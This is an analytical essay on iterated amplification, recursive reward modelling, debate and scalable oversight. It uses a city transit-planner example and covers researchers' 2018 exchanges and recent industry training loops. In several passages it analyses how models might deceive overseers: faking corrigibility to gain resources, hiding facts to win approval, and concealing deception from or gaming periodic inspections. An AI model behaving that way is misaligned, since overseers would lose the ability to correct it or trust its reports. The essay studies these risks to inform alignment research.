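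Leike and colleagues expect the user's share of the evaluation to shrink with each level of recursive reward modelling. They compare the scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and so on up to the chief executive. Someone who does little of the work can still have a lot of influence, since a chief executive can reject a plan that took a hundred people a year. But if she approves whatever her managers recommend, they are making the decisions.

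### Two statements from 2018

Christiano and colleagues wrote in the 2018 paper that the human "must be involved in this process because there is no external objective". In a November reply to Leike, Christiano wrote that the human "isn't really an essential part".

The paper's reason is easiest to see in the cost comparison between transit designs, which looks purely factual. H has to weigh money spent now against money spent later. Christiano and colleagues divide this into estimating interest rates, estimating what the funds would earn elsewhere, and evaluating "our intrinsic time preferences". Suppose design A costs $100 million more to build than design B but saves $6 million a year in maintenance for 30 years. If the city discounts future savings at 2% a year, they are worth about $134 million today, and design A is cheaper overall. At 5%, they are worth about $92 million, and design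 B is cheaper. X can look up interest rates but not how much the city ought to care about its residents in 2050. If H uses 2%, X learns to use 2%, and no later result will show that this rate gave those residents the wrong weight.

The paper's statement is about where the standard comes from. Christiano was discussing whether a person has to be at the centre of the process, and he thought it reasonably likely that people would start from "a simple 'core' for corrigible reasoning" instead.

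Hubinger describes a corrigible system as one that tolerates, or even assists in, "corrections, safeguards, and improvements". The narrowest example is an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also helps people notice and fix its mistakes.

A model can be corrigible without having the right values. It might start with a 5% discount rate when the city would prefer 2%, but it would tell the planner that the verdict depends on the rate and change it when she asked. The core therefore doesn't need to contain the right rate, as long as it leaves the choice to people and finds out what they want.

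On this reading, the two statements are compatible. People still supply the standard, but they do so by answering questions rather than by being what the model copies. This fits Christiano's next remark, that the resulting systems would presumably interact extensively with humans.

The statements conflict if "must be involved" means that a person has to take part in training. During training, the core needs a source for its discount rate. It can ask a person, which involves them directly, or it can predict what people would say. In the second case, human judgement comes in through the data behind the prediction, and nobody needs to be present. The paper's "must" is therefore probably too strong, but Christiano's comment doesn't mean that amplification can do without human judgement.

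It's also unclear whether anyone can build such a core. In an interview with Wiblin, the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal, for example by rewarding it for being willing to shut down or give up power. Others have usually treated corrigibility as a constraint on some further goal, such as making the world good, and Harms thinks that goal gives the model a reason to resist correction. But he says that essentially no empirical work has followed, which leaves Christiano's alternative to the human largely untested. It may also be hard to test. Hubinger points out that an agent rewarded for following instructions might follow them only to gain more resources, which could look just like corrigibility during training.

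### Replacing the planner

Suppose a city tries to replace its transport planner with H', the model that predicts her decisions from past transcripts. On ordinary designs, H' reproduces her questions and applies her 2%. Then somebody proposes minibuses that stop only for passengers who book through a phone app. The planner has never seen such a design either, but she might well wonder about people without smartphones. H' has no transcript in which she did. The city has lost her ability to react to something new.

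It's hard to know how much a predictor is missing. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison between rewards that models had learned from people's preferences and the true scores in nine Atari games. The learned rewards matched the scores well in some games, such as Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye. The researchers could tell how well they matched only because the true scores were available for comparison. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback throughout training, ideally with the model helping to decide when it needs more. In the city example, the planner would return part-time.

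A fixed algorithm could replace H', as a hand-written program replaced the human in the 2018 experiment. This is enough for the bus rides, because halving the number of rides always works. For transit designs, a programmer would have to write down a list of subquestions, a discount rate and a weight for construction noise. The algorithm would include a question about smartphones only if the programmer had thought of them, and it would keep using 2% even if the residents changed their minds. But the city would also benefit, because anybody could read the code, find the 2% and object to it, which is hard to do when the number is encoded in the weights of H'.

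A model that follows written principles is more flexible. If one principle is "do not make travel harder for people who have few alternatives", the model could infer that booking by phone is a problem. It would also have to decide who has few alternatives and how much the city should spend on them, so the model would settle what the city's principle means in practice. If X interprets the principles, it also learns from its own interpretations, and a slightly convenient reading in one round could become the starting point for the next.

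The city could also use a program to check answers. The program can confirm that the timetable is possible with the available buses and that 95% of homes are within 500 metres of a stop. But it leaves out any consideration that nobody turned into a test, such as whether residents would rather walk 700 metres to a faster bus.

If a program could measure everything that mattered, H would no longer need to split the question either. Christiano and colleagues note that, with an external measure of quality, an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. The scheme would then be much closer to AlphaGo Zero.

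All of these replacements still rely on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they write the principles or the code, and so know less about the cases it will apply to. Christiano's corrigible core would have an advantage here, because it could go back and ask about the minibuses.

### When the planner is wrong too

So far the planner has been treated as safe and its replacements as risky. In the discussion under Vika's post, Wei Dai objected to assuming that a human user is generally safe. He wrote that we know people to be safe only for a narrow range of inputs and environments, and that they could easily become unsafe far outside it, much as a model can fail on data unlike its training data. A very intelligent AI might push them out of that range by heavily modifying their surroundings in pursuit of its rewards. He noted that the DeepMind paper didn't discuss this problem,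 whereas Christiano's agenda at least included an attempt to deal with part of it.

The danger is greater when a model is searching for approval. Suppose the planner judges ordinary designs well, but one strange design in every hundred appeals to her far more than it should. If she sees strange designs at random, this will mislead her about 1% of the time. If a model searches a thousand of them for the one she will like best, the chance that at least one has this undeserved appeal is

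1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

and the model will probably choose it. Her judgement is the same in both cases, but the search has turned a rare mistake into the usual outcome.

Leike agreed that the problem was obviously important. Anyone who puts a human in the loop, he wrote, has to be confident that the human is aligned, or at least that they realise when their judgement is unreliable and then use some fallback or ask for help. But he considered this outside the scope of the paper, which dealt with aligning a single agent to a single user because he and his colleagues thought that was the hardest technical part. The paper also leaves aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh the preferences of different users. (A transit system has a great many users, and they disagree.)

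Wei Dai didn't think the problem could be divided so neatly. He asked Leike to imagine that the user is itself an AI, whose preferences make sense only in a narrow range of situations and are elsewhere a mixture of "I don't know" and random extrapolation. Another agent tries to help by maximising these preferences, and ends up in a situation where they are random. A naive definition would count that agent as aligned with its user, but many people would find this unacceptable. Wei Dai would accept a more modest aim, in which researchers first solve the problem for a safe user as practice for the full one, but he wanted them to be clear about what would remain unsolved.

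Wei Dai seems to have the stronger argument. Leike's fallback works well for the "I don't know" cases, because the user notices them. Random extrapolation is more dangerous because it may feel to the user like an ordinary opinion, so nothing prompts them to ask for help. "Behaviour in accordance with the user's intentions" is also a poor target when the user has no sensible intentions.

The objection also matters more for some methods than for others. Amplification can give H short, fairly familiar questions, which may keep H within the range where human judgement is reliable. In debate, a losing player has a reason to lead the judge outside that range, though the opponent has a reason to lead the judge back. H' inherits the planner's blind spots and probably adds some of its own. Choosing and training the people is therefore also part of the human contribution. Hubinger similarly expects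 HCH's alignment to depend heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow.

### Models as graders

Developers have made some of these substitutions in practice. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares pairs of answers using principles that people wrote in advance, and its choices supply part of the training signal. In the original version, the principles covered only whether answers were harmful, and people still judged case by case which answers were more helpful.

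The debate experiment that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2026 went further by having a weaker model judge every answer during training. The researchers still had to impose the word limit on the critic, and they needed the correct answers to see that training without a critic had gone wrong. They would have had only the judge's scores for a question without a known answer, such as one about transit systems.

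### A company that uses the name

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up, says that it trains language models by iterated distillation and amplification. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced its first models, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters. The personal blog Clay-Atlas (2025) notes that the method's name refers to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

The company says the amplification step uses extra computation to get a better answer, through techniques such as reasoning before answering, checking answers and sampling several responses. The distillation step then trains the model to produce the improved result directly, and the cycle repeats. If this account is accurate, the method meets the strict definition because it includes help, training and repetition. It doesn't require splitting a task into parts, and the company describes no human role in either step.

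Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) compares the method to AlphaGo. For most of its new models, the company mainly improved the answers they give without reasoning first. For the largest, with 671 billion parameters, it also provided a training signal for the reasoning itself, and it reports that this model needs 60% shorter chains of reasoning than DeepSeek R1.

The comparison with AlphaGo leaves out the rules of Go, which determine who won. Deep Cogito says that it uses the method in all domains, including those where nobody can check answers automatically, but doesn't explain how it decides which answers are better in those domains. Without some outside standard, repeating the loop can make a model more confident in its most common answer but no more accurate. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. If it samples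 five answers and takes a majority vote, the vote is right only 32% of the time. If the model learns to reproduce the vote perfectly and the process repeats, the next vote is right 19% of the time and the one after that 5%. If the model had started at 60%, the three votes would have been right 68%, 81% and 95% of the time. Deep Cogito doesn't say that it uses votes in this way, and its answer checking may do better.

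The company also describes its method as an alignment strategy that is "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". That may be fair for mathematics and code, where a test can recognise an answer that no overseer could have written. In other domains, whatever selects the better answers limits what the model can learn. The method resembles amplification, but the company's description includes nothing that corresponds to Christiano's premises about preserving alignment, which were meant to make amplification safe.

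Some human judgement clearly remains. Deep Cogito's models start from ones that other companies had already trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people. The company puts the total cost of its first eight models at under $3.5 million, a figure that includes "synthetic and human data generation". It doesn't say what the human data was or how much there was.

Later descriptions make the method less clear. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) drops the name and attributes the results to process supervision, meaning feedback on the steps of the reasoning as well as on the final answer. OpenRouter, a service that offers the model, describes the training in *Cogito v2.1 671B* (2025) as self-play with reinforcement learning. According to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026), the company uses both its original method and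 reinforcement learning, with a second neural network providing the feedback. These accounts could all be true. If so, the second network does much of the judging, and it would be useful to know who or what trained it.

Outsiders can't currently settle the matter. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* page, which covers version 2.1, lists no published training code, no data from the company's own training and no peer-reviewed paper. The company's benchmark results compare its models with those of other companies. Comparing the same model after one, two and three rounds would be more informative, since it would at least show whether the repetition helps.

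### People who approve the result

Other developers describe loops in which people have a smaller role. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes an experiment in which MiniMax had M2.7 improve another model's coding performance over more than 100 rounds. In each round, M2.7 analysed failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests. The company also says that M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of one research team's workflow, while people set the goals and step in for critical decisions. People therefore still set the standard through those goals and, presumably, through the choice of tests. MiniMax hopes to automate evaluation as well. If it does, it will matter a great deal whether people still choose what the evaluation measures.

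The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a model with 27 billion weights graded answers to practice maths problems and let it edit its own weights without any training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, while three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. This isn't iterated amplification, because every session starts from the original weights and the gains don't build on one another. Nobody has independently replicated the result.

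The correct answers supplied the standard, so by the 2018 paper's argument no human was needed. Yet the researchers want a person to approve every model the process creates. This seems sensible, because a score on maths problems shows whether an edit made the model better at maths but shows very little about what else the edit changed.

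## What the category leaves out

The category of iterated amplification excludes the model that edited its own weights, but Leike, after naming his five instances, said it wasn't obvious to him what else it excluded. The objection behind this remark is that calling a method amplification should change what we expect of it, which is only possible if other methods don't count. If every way of training AI counted, we couldn't learn anything about debate from AlphaGo Zero's success just because both are amplification.

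Others had raised a similar objection before the 2018 paper. In a forum discussion about what to call Christiano's approach, one commenter complained that "iterated distillation and amplification" was general enough to cover AlphaGo Zero. The name distinguished Christiano's approach from MIRI's but not from systems that already existed.

Ofer, a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, limited his estimates of how much safety would slow development to schemes whose distillation step is supervised learning, plus whatever makes that learning safe. Without some such limit, he wrote, one might define the approach as "iteratively create stronger and stronger safe AI systems" with all the tools one currently has. That would include asking alignment researchers to get into a room with a whiteboard and think of something new. The approach could then never turn out to be the wrong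 one, because whatever the researchers switched to would also count.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a summary that Christiano partly reviewed, gives a definition almost as wide. A system starts with ability X, amplification raises this to X + a, distillation lowers it to X + a − d, and the process repeats. This would include a cook who works out a difficult sauce with a friend's help, later makes a slightly worse one from memory, and then moves on to something harder. Christiano commented that he didn't intend a definition general enough to apply outside machine learning.

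### Christiano's replies

Christiano also replied to Leike in the comments under Vika's post, saying that iterated amplification was meant to describe the kind of training that is most natural with contemporary techniques. He thought it quite likely that training would take this form even if nobody read anything he wrote, and he pointed out that AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration had appeared at around the same time. If he is right, we should expect many instances of amplification, and the term can still be useful even if it covers all of them.

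Christiano's research aims explain why AlphaGo Zero in particular belongs on the list. In *Prize for probable problems*, he says the long-term goal should be to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. At the time he was looking for counterparts to the kind of reinforcement learning AlphaZero uses and to "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do without learning to predict the consequences. A safe counterpart to AlphaZero would naturally have much the same structure, so we can't tell from the structure which of the two is safe.

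Christiano described the concept as "an analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise". He said he hadn't done the work that would justify planting a flag, and that he had probably been naive to expect people to keep the two apart unless he took much more care. He hoped he hadn't made it too much harder for others to get credit for ideas that fit the concept. This is a good answer to part of what Wei Dai had asked, because recursive reward modelling can be an instance of amplification and still be DeepMind's own idea. Christiano understood that its inventors had arrived at it mostly independently. His reply doesn't answer the objection, though, because an analysis tool also has to distinguish between the methods it covers.

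The framework appealed to Christiano mainly because it breaks the problem of training an aligned AI into two problems that both look easier. He expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty, but dividing the problem could still help researchers find out which. If planners turned out to be good at splitting up questions about transit systems, for example, researchers could focus on distillation.

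He also said that the framework "really does narrow down the space of possibilities a lot" compared with having no idea how anyone might train an aligned AI. This is his most direct reply to the objection, and we can check it by looking for methods that don't fit the framework, some of which are in his own research programme. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* lists three promising directions, and amplification belongs to only one of them. The other two are making systems behave acceptably even in the worst case and constructing objectives that lead them to do what people intend. For instance, searching for inputs that make a model misbehave is not amplification, although a scheme based on amplification may well need it.

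### Cases near the border

Some training methods, such as plain imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, clearly fall outside the category because they don't help people make decisions. In plain imitation, a model copies experts' unaided answers. In inverse reinforcement learning, a model watches people act, infers what goals would explain their behaviour, and learns to pursue those goals. Such a model might infer from the planner's past decisions that she cares more about short waits than low fares. It might even become better than she is at achieving both, but it never helps her decide anything.

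Weak-to-strong generalisation also falls outside the category. A weaker supervisor labels examples for a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor meant and not the supervisor's mistakes, but the supervisor's own judgement does not improve. A chain in which each model supervises a stronger one would have training and repetition but still no amplification step.

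Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is reward modelling applied to a model's answers, is harder to place. Since people judge without assistance, there seems to be no help here either. But suppose that the model gives a good answer 40% of the time and that people always recognise one. If the model produces two answers and a person picks the better, the chance of ending up with a good one is

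1 − 0.6² = 64%

A model does better with a person choosing between two of its answers than it does alone. Training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely, and the improved model produces the next pair. Read loosely, this process consists of help, training and repetition, but so does almost any training that works by trial and selection, which makes Leike's puzzlement easy to understand.

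In RLHF, the judge doesn't improve. If both answers are too hard for the person to assess, they can only guess which is better, and the 64% falls back to 40%. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by Leike, proposes adding a second model that points out possible bugs, as CriticGPT did. Adding such assistants turns RLHF into recursive reward modelling. So it makes sense to require that the new model do more in the next round than supply better candidates.

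When a program can check the answers, as Lean checks proofs, training works as it does in RLHF, except that the program selects which answers to reinforce. The program doesn't improve either, but it doesn't need to within its domain, because it can already check the answers there.

The definition is hardest to apply to a model trained on its own majority vote. Copies of the model supply all the help, and the new model casts the votes in the next round, so the method fits the formula more neatly than RLHF does. But the method has no outside standard for a good answer. If the model gives one particular wrong answer to a question more than half the time, voting makes it less accurate on that question, as the earlier calculation showed, and there is no amplification. So a single training run could amplify the model on some questions and not on others, and its developers might not know which.

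The table shows whether Leike's methods and these cases meet the five conditions from the checklist. "Loosely" means the method meets the condition only on a generous reading. A "no" under training means there is no improved result to learn from, even if a model learns something.

| Method | Help | Training on the result | Repetition with the new model helping | Human standard | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
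| Debate | Yes, from opponents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loosely |
| Factored cognition | Yes | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Imitating expert reasoning, full loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive reward modelling | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one model fills all the roles | Yes | Of the evaluation only |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain imitation | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | No | No | No | Yes | No |
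| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | No | No | Yes, as intended | No |
| RLHF | Loosely | Yes | Loosely | Yes | No |
| Automatically checked answers | Loosely | Yes | Loosely | No | No |
| Own majority vote | If the vote is usually right | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Three of the six extra cases fail the strict definition, so the objection is wrong if it means that the category excludes nothing. But the definition gives some odd results; for example, a model that learns from its own votes fits the category better than one that learns from people.

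Whether debate and AlphaGo Zero count as amplification depends on which conditions we require. If help, training and repetition are enough, AlphaGo Zero counts, and so does debate as long as opponents can provide the help. If we also require a human standard, debate still counts but AlphaGo Zero doesn't. If we require splitting as well, debate counts only if choosing what to dispute is a form of splitting. If we require splitting but not a human standard, AlphaGo Zero qualifies more easily than debate. Because the conditions don't all matter equally, counting how many a method meets doesn't settle much.

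Leike's five methods do have something in common. Splitting, read loosely, is the only condition that all five meet and all six of the other cases fail. This may be what he noticed. But splitting alone would be far too broad a definition, since every computer program does it.

### Other ways to sort the methods

Hubinger's list of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI is useful here because he didn't require them to fit any one framework. Five have amplification in their names, and recursive reward modelling is a sixth instance of it. Debate is one of the remaining five. Another, "microscope AI", has developers train a model to predict data and then study what it has learned, so that people understand more and make the decisions themselves. This arguably amplifies the people, but no model learns from the result. "STEM AI" trains a model only on science, engineering and mathematics,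 in the hope that a model that never reasons about people will be less able to deceive them. These alternatives support Christiano's claim that his framework narrows the options.

Hubinger also separates methods by their training signal. Besides imitative amplification, he describes an approval-based version, in which the model learns to produce answers that the assisted person approves of. Both are amplification on any reasonable definition, but Hubinger argues that approval directly rewards the model for fooling the person. Such a model might hide facts from its overseer, or favour ideas that sound compelling but turn out to be useless. If the flaw takes a long time to show, as it would in a transit system, the method will look better than it is. Hubinger adds that the ideal limit can still be HCH if "approval" measures how close the model's answer is to what the person would have done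 before seeing it.

Even two versions of imitative amplification can fail differently. In one, an overseer inspects the model periodically, and a model that becomes deceptive between inspections may have learned to hide the deception. In the other, the inspections are part of training, which might prevent deception from developing but might also teach the model to pass inspections. Hubinger expects both versions to have the same ideal limit. He assesses "outer alignment", whether we would like a model that really pursued the training objective, separately from "inner alignment", whether training produces such a model, a distinction Christiano's formula doesn't draw.

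The label "scalable oversight" has since become common. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, uses it for techniques that increase people's ability to give feedback on complex tasks. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes scalable oversight as training AIs to help us supervise, and presents it as one of two broad directions for tasks that people can't judge. Hase's *Scalable Reward Learning*, a set of lecture slides that cites work up to 2025, also names two directions. Scalable oversight is meant to improve our ability to evaluate, while weak-to-strong generalisation is meant to make models "just generalize correctly". The category clearly excludes AlphaGo Zero, because people can tell who won a game of Go without help.

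The label is less stable than the slides suggest. In December 2025, a forum's reference entry, *Scalable Oversight*, described the term as an approach to AI control in which AIs supervise each other, and said people used to think of it as a set of alignment techniques. By April 2026, an editor had rewritten the entry to define the term as the problem of supervising AIs reliably even as they become smarter than humans. Both versions list debate and iterated amplification side by side as variants, which is closer to Christiano's view in 2018 than to Leike's.

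One researcher who works on debate has suggested dropping the term because people use it in so many conflicting ways, and mostly uses "recursive techniques for reward generation" instead. That phrase fits debate and recursive reward modelling, but it fits imitative amplification less well because that method produces answers to copy, not a reward. Another proposal is "recursive oversight", for methods that build stronger oversight out of weaker oversight. Its proposer thought it would include iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling but not debate.

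### Which grouping predicts failure?

Christiano hoped that work on amplification in general would help people analyse recursive reward modelling, and that they would learn something about amplification from experience with recursive reward modelling. This suggests that we can compare the groupings by asking whether a failure in one member should make us worry about the others.

The training signal is the best guide to whether a model might learn to fool its judge. Debate, recursive reward modelling and RLHF all reward a model for a favourable verdict, which encourages it to learn what persuades the judge, as the models that Kenton and colleagues trained did. The strict category of amplification is a poor guide to this risk because it leaves out RLHF and groups debate with AlphaGo Zero. The rules of Go determine AlphaGo Zero's reward, so it has no judge to persuade.

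The category is more helpful for understanding blind spots. A model trained by amplification could have gaps in the questions it practises on, much as KataGo's games against itself rarely included ring-shaped groups of stones. Somebody who sorted methods only by training signal would have little reason to connect the two. This is probably the best argument for keeping AlphaGo Zero in the category.

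Scalable oversight draws attention to the problem of trusting the helpers. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem because the argument for a new system's safety relies on the safety of the assistant that helped supervise it, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant in the first place. Recursive reward modelling starts with an agent whose work the user can judge without help, but good work on simple tasks doesn't prove that this agent is safe, and later agents' safety depends on its safety. Debate is less vulnerable to this problem, at least in theory, because it doesn't assume that either player is trustworthy. AlphaGo Zero avoids it entirely because it could start from random moves, which nobody had to trust.

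Wei Dai originally asked about recursive reward modelling and Christiano's agenda. These two share all three weaknesses if the agenda uses approval for distillation, as Christiano preferred, so Dai was right to suspect that they were not independent bets. AlphaGo Zero shares only the blind spots with them, so its success is weak evidence that either would be safe.
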